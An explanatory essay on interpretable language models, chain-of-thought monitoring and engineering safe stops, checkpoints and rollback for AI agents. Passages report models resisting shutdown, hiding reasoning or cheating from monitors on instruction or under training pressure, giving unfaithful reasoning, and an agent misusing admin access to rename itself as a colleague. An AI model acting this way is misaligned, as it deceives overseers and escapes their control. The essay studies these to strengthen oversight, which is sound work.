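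Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Suppose a neural network sorts apples from photographs, sending some to the shops and the rest to be juiced. An engineer trains a probe on the finished network and finds that its activations encode whether an apple is bruised. The network might still be sorting by the colour of the crate in the background, because one orchard uses green crates and also bruises its apples.

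### Tables and photographs

People can read the whole calculation of a sufficiently simple model. In a generalized additive model, each measurement contributes separately to the result:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

If the packer records each apple's sugar content and days in storage, $f_1$ is a curve for sugar and $f_2$ is a curve for storage time. An apple might start with 1 point, gain 2 for sugar and lose 4 for storage time. Its total is −1, so it goes to the press, and anyone can see why from the points.

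Critics have traditionally objected that such a model loses accuracy because it ignores interactions between measurements. For example, forty days in storage may ruin an apple in a warm shed but leave one in a cold store unharmed. The developer can add a term for each pair of measurements, but 10 measurements make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Nobody can keep thousands of graphs in mind.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this trade-off is often absent for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already measure something useful. If sugar and age contain most of the relevant information, a large network can add little. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), an official guide for the British public sector, is more cautious. It recommends standard interpretable techniques "when possible" and has a separate guideline for black-box systems.

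The reply to Rudin is that photographs and text have no such columns. A photograph may have a million pixels, and the brightness of any one means nothing by itself, so an additive model of pixels would be easy to read but useless for sorting apples. Words have the same problem, since the effect of "not" depends on what follows it. Gao, Meng and colleagues write that models built to be transparent have historically lacked the expressive power needed for complex language tasks.

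Rudin's argument and the reply are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. The harder question is whether a model can turn a photograph or a sentence into meaningful columns of data and then base its decisions on them.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages. A network converts the photograph into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and a simple formula makes the decision from those scores alone. With invented numbers, one apple might look like this:

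| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised | 0.9 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Ripe | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Wormhole | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | −1.6 |

The total is negative, so the apple goes to the press. If an inspector sees that the "bruise" is only a shadow, she can set that score to zero. The total becomes 1.1, and the apple goes to the shops. Correcting the probe's reading on the black-box network would not have changed the network's decision.

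The bottleneck takes extra labour, because somebody has to mark bruises and wormholes on the training photographs as well as the right decision. It may also reduce accuracy. If frost damage isn't on the list, the formula can't take it into account, even if the first network could detect it. The developer can add a side channel, which passes some unnamed numbers to the formula along with the concepts. The sorter may then catch the frost damage, but nobody can tell what those numbers mean.

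A bottleneck can also leak. The first network might learn to give frosted apples a bruise score of 0.63, and the second stage might learn to treat that score as a sign of frost, while the inspector would read it as a moderate bruise. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having a model describe each image in ordinary words and training the classifier only on that text. This also means they don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. But the captioning model remains opaque, and if its description omits the frost, the classifier can't take it into account.

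### A language model built from concepts

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the developer Guide Labs, applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic annotator first tagged more than a trillion tokens of text using a library of over 33,000 concepts. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens within a block instead of always writing from left to right. Before it scores the candidates for a token, it rewrites its activations as a sum:

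$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ combines at most 32 named concepts, $\hat{u}$ combines at most 128 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each candidate token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

Suppose a model is completing the text "The bruised apples went to make", and its score for "juice" gets 1.5 from named concepts, 1.2 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues measure the share that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, which is 90 per cent here and averages 87.6 per cent for Steerling. But named concepts supply only half the score in this example, so a high share doesn't mean that a person could understand most of the prediction.

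The researchers trained small models with and without the concepts, using amounts of computation that spanned a factor of about a thousand. They conclude that the penalty for including concepts is small and doesn't grow with scale. This is partly because the concepts take up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. With $n$ concepts and $d$ activations per token, the named concepts need about $2dn$ parameters, while the rest of the network grows roughly with $d^2$ times the number of layers. The concept module takes up 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling. The overhead in tiny models is therefore misleading. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), for example, a plain four-layer language model has 4.21 million parameters, and the versions with concepts have between 4.92 and 9.78 million.

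The evidence about performance is harder to read. Madsen and colleagues fitted the best achievable loss (the average error in predicting text) to a power of the computation $C$:

$$\mathcal{L} \propto C^{\alpha}$$

Adding concepts changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for ordinary models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. Taken literally, these numbers mean that the interpretable models improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. The researchers warn against this reading because the smallest concept models do unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steeper. Steerling's actual loss of 2.72 supports their warning. Extending the steep line predicted 2.25, while a curve that levels off predicted 2.61. The matched pairs are all far smaller than Steerling, which has 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how much better it would have been without its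 concepts.

At full size, the comparison is with other developers' models. Steerling's training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation:

| Base model | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **46.4** | **44.4** |
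| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling's average is about 11 per cent below the mean of the other six and 23 per cent below the best. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the school mathematics test, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after a final stage of training with extra mathematics and code. Without that test, it averages 52.9, against 54.0 and 54.6 for the two older models.

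Some of the gap to the stronger models surely comes from less training, and some may come from the concepts, but we can't tell from this table how much each contributes. The table does show that an interpretable language model doesn't have to be a toy, as people used to think. We don't know whether the same design would work as well in a model trained with the resources of the largest laboratories, and the figures so far come from the developer.

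### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers tried a stricter approach, in which people can follow the calculation itself as well as the concepts it produces. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly every neuron connects to many others, and one neuron may have several unrelated functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

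They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts (a circuit) that could still do it. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects a quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside such a circuit at its average value, but its performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. These tests give much stronger evidence than a probe does that the model relies on the circuit.

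Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and at inference. In Leike's proposed unit, this is an alignment tax of at least 9,900 per cent. Chips multiply whole blocks of numbers quickly, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They explained three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

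At a fixed size, removing more weights made the models more readable but worse at predicting text. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both readability and prediction. So within this range, a developer could make a model more readable without making it less capable by training a larger network, though this would be too expensive for a commercial assistant.

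A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models. But it, too, studied small models.

Using sparse models to explain dense ones may cost less than deploying sparse models. The developer would pay for the sparse model during research, and customers would keep using the faster dense one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened the text, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close with the other mark. These experiments used four-layer models, and the developer would still have to explain a dense model that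 wasn't designed to be understood.

### Paying for readability in tokens

Reasoning models offer a kind of readability without an unusual architecture. They write a chain of thought because it improves their answers, and a person or a monitor can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) measures whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer (coverage). It found that several frontier models did well on both, but warned that changes in training or architecture could end this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from competing laboratories, called the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way "new and fragile".

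A developer can get more of this readability by using a smaller model that reasons at length to match a larger one. OpenAI calls the extra inference this requires the monitorability tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fruit packer wants a delivery schedule. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. At two operations per parameter per token, the large model performs 200 trillion operations and the small one 320 trillion, so the tax is 60 per cent. If the small model generates tokens three times as fast, the packer waits about 2.7 times as long. The monitor also has to read eight times as many tokens.

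OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that monitorability generally improves with the length of the chain of thought, and that monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than those that see only the model's actions.

But the same document, which accompanied the release of OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning from earlier models. Most of the drop comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal and longer lengths of reasoning, much of the difference disappeared.

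Astra writes less partly because it can do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra and Sol mathematics competition problems and allowed no written reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

Weakness does help with this kind of interpretability, which relies on a model's written reasoning. A model that can't schedule forty deliveries without writing out the steps has to leave a record. A more capable model can skip them, so the developer must either accept a less complete record or spend extra computation on written reasoning that the model no longer needs. It isn't clear that the extra reasoning would help, since text that a model doesn't need for its answer may have little to do with how it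 reached that answer.

A monitor given only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, though one given everything generally did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the concern about deliberate evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, was less reassured. He wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

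### When the written reasons are not the real ones

Extra reasoning tokens are worth generating only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checking whether the answers change. If a hint changes the answers, faithful reasoning should mention it.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the change was a patient's opinion in a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. Astra remained less monitorable than Sol on this test even when it reasoned at length, so paying for more tokens would not have solved the problem. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those acknowledgments.

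A more direct test is to tell a model what to write in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions with an added instruction, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

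The model can't have used that text to reach its answer, so by Gao and Meng's criterion the text doesn't explain the answer. But the question required only a fact, not a calculation. When OpenAI chose problems that Astra could solve only with a long chain of thought, and told it to keep that work hidden, a monitor with the full record always detected it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about hard tasks than about easy ones, although more tasks become easy as models improve.

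### The price of leaving the reasoning alone

Training a model not to produce bad reasoning may remove the evidence of bad behaviour and leave the behaviour. Suppose a coding model cheats on 10 tasks in 100, and its reasoning mentions the cheating on nine of them. If the developer penalises every mention, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less. In the worst case, it still cheats on 10 tasks but never mentions it, and a monitor that relies on those mentions detects none of the cheating.

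A developer that wants the chain of thought to be reliable evidence of a model's reasoning therefore has to avoid rewarding or penalising it, and so gives up a useful training signal. The developer can't train the reasoning to be brief, polite and fit for customers, or directly correct a bad habit of reasoning that happens to lead to right answers. If it hides the raw text and supplies summaries, it has to generate them, and customers who rely on them see less of the reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

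A model's chain of thought may not stay informative even if training puts no direct pressure on it. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its chain of thought, but the model's control over what it wrote there still increased during reinforcement learning. This had not happened with previous models, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

Forkast blames an architecture with "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to solve problems without writing, which rose at the same time. If the architecture did turn out to be responsible, some of Astra's capability would have come from a change that directly made it less readable.

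### Faults that people found by understanding a model

Understanding a model can also help people improve it, which offsets some of the performance lost by making it understandable and could in principle outweigh that loss. The best example comes from the sparse models, one of which had to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues worked out that the model detected opening brackets and then averaged that signal over all the preceding text.

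Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 tokens give 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to detect that it was inside a nested list if the list was long enough, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting stray opening brackets in an earlier comment. The long-list error also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which nobody could read. A few days of studying a small, inefficient model had exposed a bug in them that ordinary tests with short lists might never have found.

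Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has credited reading the chain of thought with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Reading it also exposes faulty tests. In some cases, a monitor had apparently failed to notice Astra acting without a user's consent. OpenAI's staff read these cases and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, not hidden reasoning.

Madsen and colleagues added short phases to Steerling's training that taught it to respond when someone strengthens a concept by hand. This improved control over its output, and an engineer can then suppress an unwanted concept without retraining the model. Steerling's average on five ability tests stayed at about 52 per cent, so the added control caused no measurable loss of ability. This comparison doesn't show whether the underlying concept module had already reduced the model's ability.

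No one has yet repaired a fault found this way and compared the gain with any loss from the interpretable design. A net gain is most likely where developers already want the design for other reasons. For example, many large models are mixtures of experts, which save computation by using only a few of their components for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that individual experts often have jobs that can be described briefly, such as completing acronyms in genomics, though it doesn't claim that each expert has only one job. It suggests that making the mixtures sparser could make them easier to understand as well as more efficient.

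## What has to be built so that a system can be stopped safely?

Someone who knows why an AI travel agent is about to buy the wrong ticket still needs a way to stop the agent. Closing the program it runs in may leave the booking half finished.

Suppose the agent is arranging a trip to Chicago. It charges $420 to the company card for a flight, emails a client to confirm a meeting on Tuesday, and starts a second agent to look for a hotel. The travel office then notices that the trip should be a week later, and ends the agent's process before it has recorded the booking. The agent won't buy anything else, but several things remain:

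| What the stop leaves behind | What the office can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A $420 charge with no matching record | Find the charge and ask for a refund | The cancellation fee |
| A seat in the employee's name | Cancel it and book the later flight | Any rise in the later fare |
| An email telling the client to expect a visit on Tuesday | Send a correction | Any plans the client has already changed |
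| A second agent still looking for a hotel | Stop it separately | Any non-refundable room it has booked |

The missing record makes everything else harder to fix, because the office may not know the flight exists. If a clerk requests the trip again, the company could pay for two flights.

A refund is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can offset them fully, partly or not at all. The flight can be only partly offset if the airline keeps a $50 fee. The email can't be offset at all, because a correction doesn't unsend it. Tallam's design requires explicit permission for any action that nothing can offset.

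Few researchers have built systems that can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving that information and only 27 offer any kind of rollback, a return to an earlier state. The 27 include systems that restore the agent's own records, unwind a half-finished workflow, or reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say 27 is almost certainly an overcount of the systems that can reverse outside effects. The survey isn't a complete census, but the gap between work on retrieval and work on rollback is large.

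### A stop outside the model

In tests, models have sometimes worked around attempts to shut them down, so a stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. A model may not follow an instruction such as "stop if a manager tells you to", which is only part of its input. A reliable stop acts on what surrounds the model: the server that runs it, the program that executes its tool calls, and the passwords and card details that those calls use. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with.

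The travel company could give the card details to a control program instead of the agent. The agent would send a payment request, and the control program would pay only if nobody had pressed stop. The office could then block purchases even if the agent's process no longer responded.

The company has to build this program, secure it, keep it running and decide what happens if it breaks down. If payments continue without the program, the office can no longer stop the agent, but if they halt, the agent can't work. Tallam chooses to halt, so an action goes ahead only if every relevant check confirms it. With a control program that works 99.9 per cent of the time, this rule would block purchases for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

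The agent must also be unable to change the rules that the control program enforces. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested a separate process that owned the data an agent tried to change and accepted only authorised requests. In one set of tests, the process blocked all 84 attempts to bypass it. In another, they replaced the program that started the process with one that gave it a longer list of permitted actions, and the process then carried out an action the original rules didn't allow.

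Zhang and Liu checked the record of that action against two lists of expected rules. The first came from the replaced program, and the check found nothing wrong because the list had changed along with the behaviour. The second was a copy they had saved beforehand, and the check detected the mismatch, but only after the action had taken effect. Similarly, a travel office that checks its payment rules every evening may discover an unauthorised flight booked that morning, but it still has to cancel the booking.

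Stopping a system at the wrong moment can cause trouble. If the control program cuts the connection just after sending a payment request, nobody knows whether the bank received it. The usual precaution is to log the intention first, for example "about to pay $420 for trip 1187", and the result afterwards. If the log contains an intention without a result, the office knows which payment to ask the bank about.

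### Pausing and redirecting

The office could often correct the Chicago trip without ending it. Tallam describes six ways to intervene:

| Intervention | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until someone or something resolves a problem | Hold the payment while the office checks the date |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a higher authority | Ask a manager about a fare above $800 |
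| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Allow searches but not purchases |
| Modify | Changes an action before it takes effect | Replace this Tuesday's date with next Tuesday's |
| Defer | Waits for a condition, up to a deadline | Wait until 5 p.m. for the visa office to reply |
| Rollback | Returns to a checkpoint and offsets what the agent has done since | Cancel the flight and plan the trip again |

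IBM's AGENTSAFE framework similarly recommends responding in stages. An operator would first limit how often the agent can use its tools, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases.

Intervening is much easier before an action leaves the company's systems. Tallam identifies seven points at which a control program can step in, from when the agent forms a plan to when the record is sealed. The fifth is when a tool call goes out. Until then, the office can stop the flight booking by discarding the request, but afterwards it needs a refund. The earliest point is the most useful because the office could catch the wrong date before the agent had searched for anything. However, Tallam notes that most current agent software offers the least access at that point.

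The decisions take little computation. In Tallam's implementation of the part that applies the rules, each one took less than ten microseconds. The larger burden is rebuilding the agent's software so that it can suspend its work, save the right information at each point and continue later. Tallam hasn't tested the complete design with working agents.

A pause can leave the agent with outdated information. During a two-hour pause, the fare may rise, the airline may release the seat, and the agent's login may expire. The software therefore has to recheck all three before it continues, which requires more tool calls and sometimes a new plan.

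Modifying an agent's action can make its messages inconsistent with what it actually does. In Tallam's design, the agent continues as if it had chosen the modified action itself. If the control program moves a flight by a week without notifying the agent, the agent may never correct an earlier email that promised a visit this Tuesday.

Redirecting an agent may also change its next step without removing the mistake behind it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, a corrective response followed the error, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. A language model classified the failures, and Wang and colleagues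 do not report checking its classifications against human judgments.

The travel office should therefore correct the date everywhere the agent has stored it, including its notes and its instructions to the hotel agent. Only adding "the trip is next week" to the end of a long conversation may leave the old date in all of those places.

### Permissions that expire, and agents that start other agents

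The office can also limit an agent by withdrawing its permissions. In Tallam's design, authority passes along a chain, and nobody can hand on more than they have. If $K_i$ is the set of permissions at step $i$, an agent at the end of a chain with $n$ steps after the first can use only the permissions that appear at every step:

$$K^* = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i$$

Suppose an employee may book any travel up to $2,000. She lets an AI travel agent book flights and hotels up to $1,500, and that agent lets a flight agent book flights up to $800. The flight agent can't book a hotel or a $900 flight, whatever the other agents tell it. Each permission also has an expiry time, which can be earlier than that of the permission it came from but never later.

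Withdrawing a permission partway along the chain may not take effect immediately. Tallam's chain records what each party could do when it delegated the work. If the office later withdraws the travel agent's right to buy flights, the flight agent keeps its own right until it expires or the control program narrows it. If permissions expire after ten minutes, the flight agent could keep buying for up to ten minutes. A shorter expiry time reduces the risk but requires more renewals, each of which can fail.

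Expiry can also leave a task unfinished. If the agent's access runs out after it pays but before it records the booking, the record is missing, as before. Withdrawing access to the airline's system creates a similar problem, because the agent may need that access to cancel the ticket. Tallam proposes that a rule permitting an action should also permit the action that offsets it. If the office no longer trusts the agent, giving the control program the power to cancel would be safer.

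Stopping one agent may leave the agents it started still running. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe an agent that prepares a financial report by delegating the search, the extraction of figures and the analysis to three others. They warn that accountability is hard to trace in large networks of agents, and that central oversight may not be possible. Central oversight is more manageable for one company's travel bookings, where the control program can keep a register of every agent, recording which agent started it, what it is allowed to do and which purchases it hasn't finished.

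The register has to be complete to be useful. If the travel agent can start another agent through an outside service, the office may never learn that the new agent exists. Stopping every registered agent at once could leave several purchases half finished instead of one. It is safer to block new purchases, let payments already in progress finish, record them, and only then end the processes.

### How often to save

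A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's goal, conversation, files and progress. It lets the agent resume partway through a task after a stop. In one of Zhang and Liu's experiments, a program working on a document or table failed at step 2, 4 or 8. Restarting from the beginning took 2, 4 or 8 extra attempts, respectively, while resuming from a checkpoint made just before the failure took one each time. Zhang and Liu counted actions and didn't measure time or money.

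Saving takes time too, so there is a best interval between checkpoints. Let $\delta$ be the time needed to save, $\tau$ the working time between saves, and $M$ the average time between interruptions. The share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work that the agent has to repeat, since an interruption comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when the terms are equal, which gives a rule that engineers call Young's approximation:

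$$\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

If saving takes 1 minute and interruptions come every 8 hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 480), or about 31 minutes. The agent then loses about 6.5 per cent of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work. Saving every 5 minutes would raise the loss to about 21 per cent, nearly all of it from saving, while saving every 4 hours would raise it to about 25 per cent, nearly all of it from repeating work.

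The best interval depends on both quantities:

| Time to save | Average time between interruptions | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 hours | 31 minutes | 6.5% |
| 1 second | 8 hours | 4 minutes | 0.8% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 11 minutes | 18% |

The one-second case shows why Tallam recommends saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. A full copy takes longer to save as the agent's conversation grows. The last row shows that frequent interruptions cause large losses even with well-chosen checkpoints. The formula assumes that interruptions come at random and that restoring a checkpoint takes no time, so the true losses would be somewhat higher.

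An agent that spends money should save a checkpoint before and after every payment, whatever interval the formula gives for the hours of searching in between. If it last saved at 10:00 and bought a flight at 10:20, restoring that checkpoint at 10:25 would erase its memory of the purchase.

A checkpoint also has to cover both the agent and its environment. If an operator restores an itinerary file but not the conversation, the agent may proceed as if its deleted edits were still there. General tools can restore files and running programs, but according to *AgentRewind* (2026), they mostly don't provide a recovery process for the agent itself. The *AgentRewind* system restores the conversation and the environment together. It also keeps a separate memory of failed attempts so that the agent doesn't make the same choices again after it is restored.

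### Offsetting what has already happened

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse what the agent has already done in outside systems, such as those of an airline or a bank. Tallam's version of rollback therefore includes a list of everything the agent has done since the checkpoint, with an action to offset each item. This comes from the saga pattern, an established method that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with one that reverses it. If the agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

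This adds work for every tool the agent can use. A booking tool needs a matching cancellation tool, and the software has to keep the booking number somewhere that a rollback won't erase. Developers also have to learn the cancellation terms. For example, a hotel may refund the full price until 6 p.m. and nothing afterwards.

Compensating actions can also fail. The airline's website may be down when the software tries to cancel. If the software tries again because it never received a reply, it may cancel the replacement flight or claim a second refund. Other agents may also have relied on the original booking. If one has reserved a dinner in Chicago for Tuesday, cancelling the flight leaves that reservation unused. Tallam proposes checking for such conflicts between agents but doesn't specify how.

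The company can avoid some compensation by paying more at the start. Suppose the $420 ticket is worth nothing if cancelled, and a refundable ticket costs $60 more. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the company cancels more than one trip in eight (60 ÷ 480), even before counting staff time spent on mistakes. The agent can choose the same itinerary with either fare.

Some effects are easy to reverse but hard to notice. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to its starting point would not have corrected the name, and the operator would have to know about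 the change to reverse it. A log of every change the agent made to outside systems would show it, and withholding permission to edit the staff directory would have prevented it.

### Resuming without repeating the mistake

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make it repeat a payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make transfers through a simulated bank that rejected any request with a reference number it had already seen. They saved a checkpoint before the transfer and restored it afterwards. The agent paid again in all 10 trials, but never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore.

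The bank's protection failed because it depended on repeated requests being identical. An ordinary program resends the same request with the same reference number, but a language model writes the request afresh. Here it created a new number each time, so the bank treated the second transfer as a new one. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences can still change the text. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once.

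The control program could assign the reference number itself and store it outside the checkpoint. This works if the restored agent requests the same flight again, but if it picks a different one, the old number no longer matches the purchase. Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and using a small model to compare new requests with the log. If a new request means the same thing as a logged one, the software returns the earlier result without paying again. If it differs, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They haven't evaluated this proposal, and note that the small model could misjudge a request.

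Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested this with single-use approvals. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it. The travel company should therefore keep a manager's permission to buy one flight in the payment system, where restoring the agent can't make it valid again.

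The newest checkpoint may be the wrong one to resume from. In four of Zhang and Liu's scenarios, a program saved an approved version of a document or table, and then a newer version that either failed a check or broke another rule. A system that always restored the newest version restored the unacceptable one all four times, while a system that recorded which versions were acceptable always restored the approved one. Zhang and Liu repeated the test with 20 documents written by a language model and got the same result in every case.

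Yet both systems repaired their documents, and every final version in these comparisons passed its checks. The starting point still matters if the agent can act before it finishes the repair, for example by emailing the itinerary with the wrong date. It also matters if the checks are incomplete, because the rejected version may contain a fault they don't test for. The perfect scores show that the second system followed its rules, but Zhang and Liu wrote those rules, and a real company would have to decide for itself which versions to trust.

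Sometimes the software shouldn't resume. In another experiment, Zhang and Liu varied whether the evidence supporting a checkpoint was still valid and whether the result of an outside action was unknown. Their system made the right decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and refusing in 24. If the bank hasn't confirmed the $420 payment, the travel agent should wait for the bank's answer before it tries to pay again.

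Even a perfect restore would leave many faults in place. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. In the other four, the fault had already spread to information that several agents shared. The researchers didn't rerun the agents to test these judgements. None of the runs harmed an outside system, so we can't tell from them how often payments or messages would have made recovery harder.

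The errors also began early. In the larger of Wang and colleagues' two collections, the median error entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, which would be about 86 minutes into an eight-hour task. With a checkpoint roughly every 31 minutes, only the first two would be free of the error, so an operator who kept just the latest few would have no error-free checkpoint to restore.

### Approval as a planned interruption

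Asking a person for approval stops the agent before it does anything that would need undoing. Tomašev and colleagues recommend human checks before agents' payments and messages affect real systems. The agent has to save its state and wait for an answer, so approval needs much of the same machinery as an emergency pause.

The wait depends on how the company arranges the requests. If a manager takes ten minutes to answer each request, and the agent asks about the flight, the hotel and the car one at a time, booking the trip takes 30 minutes longer. A single request for all three adds only ten minutes. But the manager might not answer until the next morning, when the flight costs $480, so the approval should state a maximum price and an expiry time. The agent can then tell whether the approval still applies.

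People also pay less attention as requests accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager gets 1,000 requests a week and 10 of them are wrong. If the manager spends a minute on each, the review takes almost 17 hours and catches nine of the mistakes. At three seconds each, it takes 50 minutes and catches two. The quicker review still delays the work but gives the company little protection. If the agent asked only about non-refundable purchases and messages to clients, the manager might get 100 requests a week and could read them all carefully in less than two hours.

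Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including in its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to Blockchain News. After about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

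These figures suggest that many experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead step in when they see something wrong. They don't show that this is as safe as checking in advance. The product's settings may also explain part of the change. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted in The Greek Courier, notes that some users may be changing this to suit themselves as they get to know the product.

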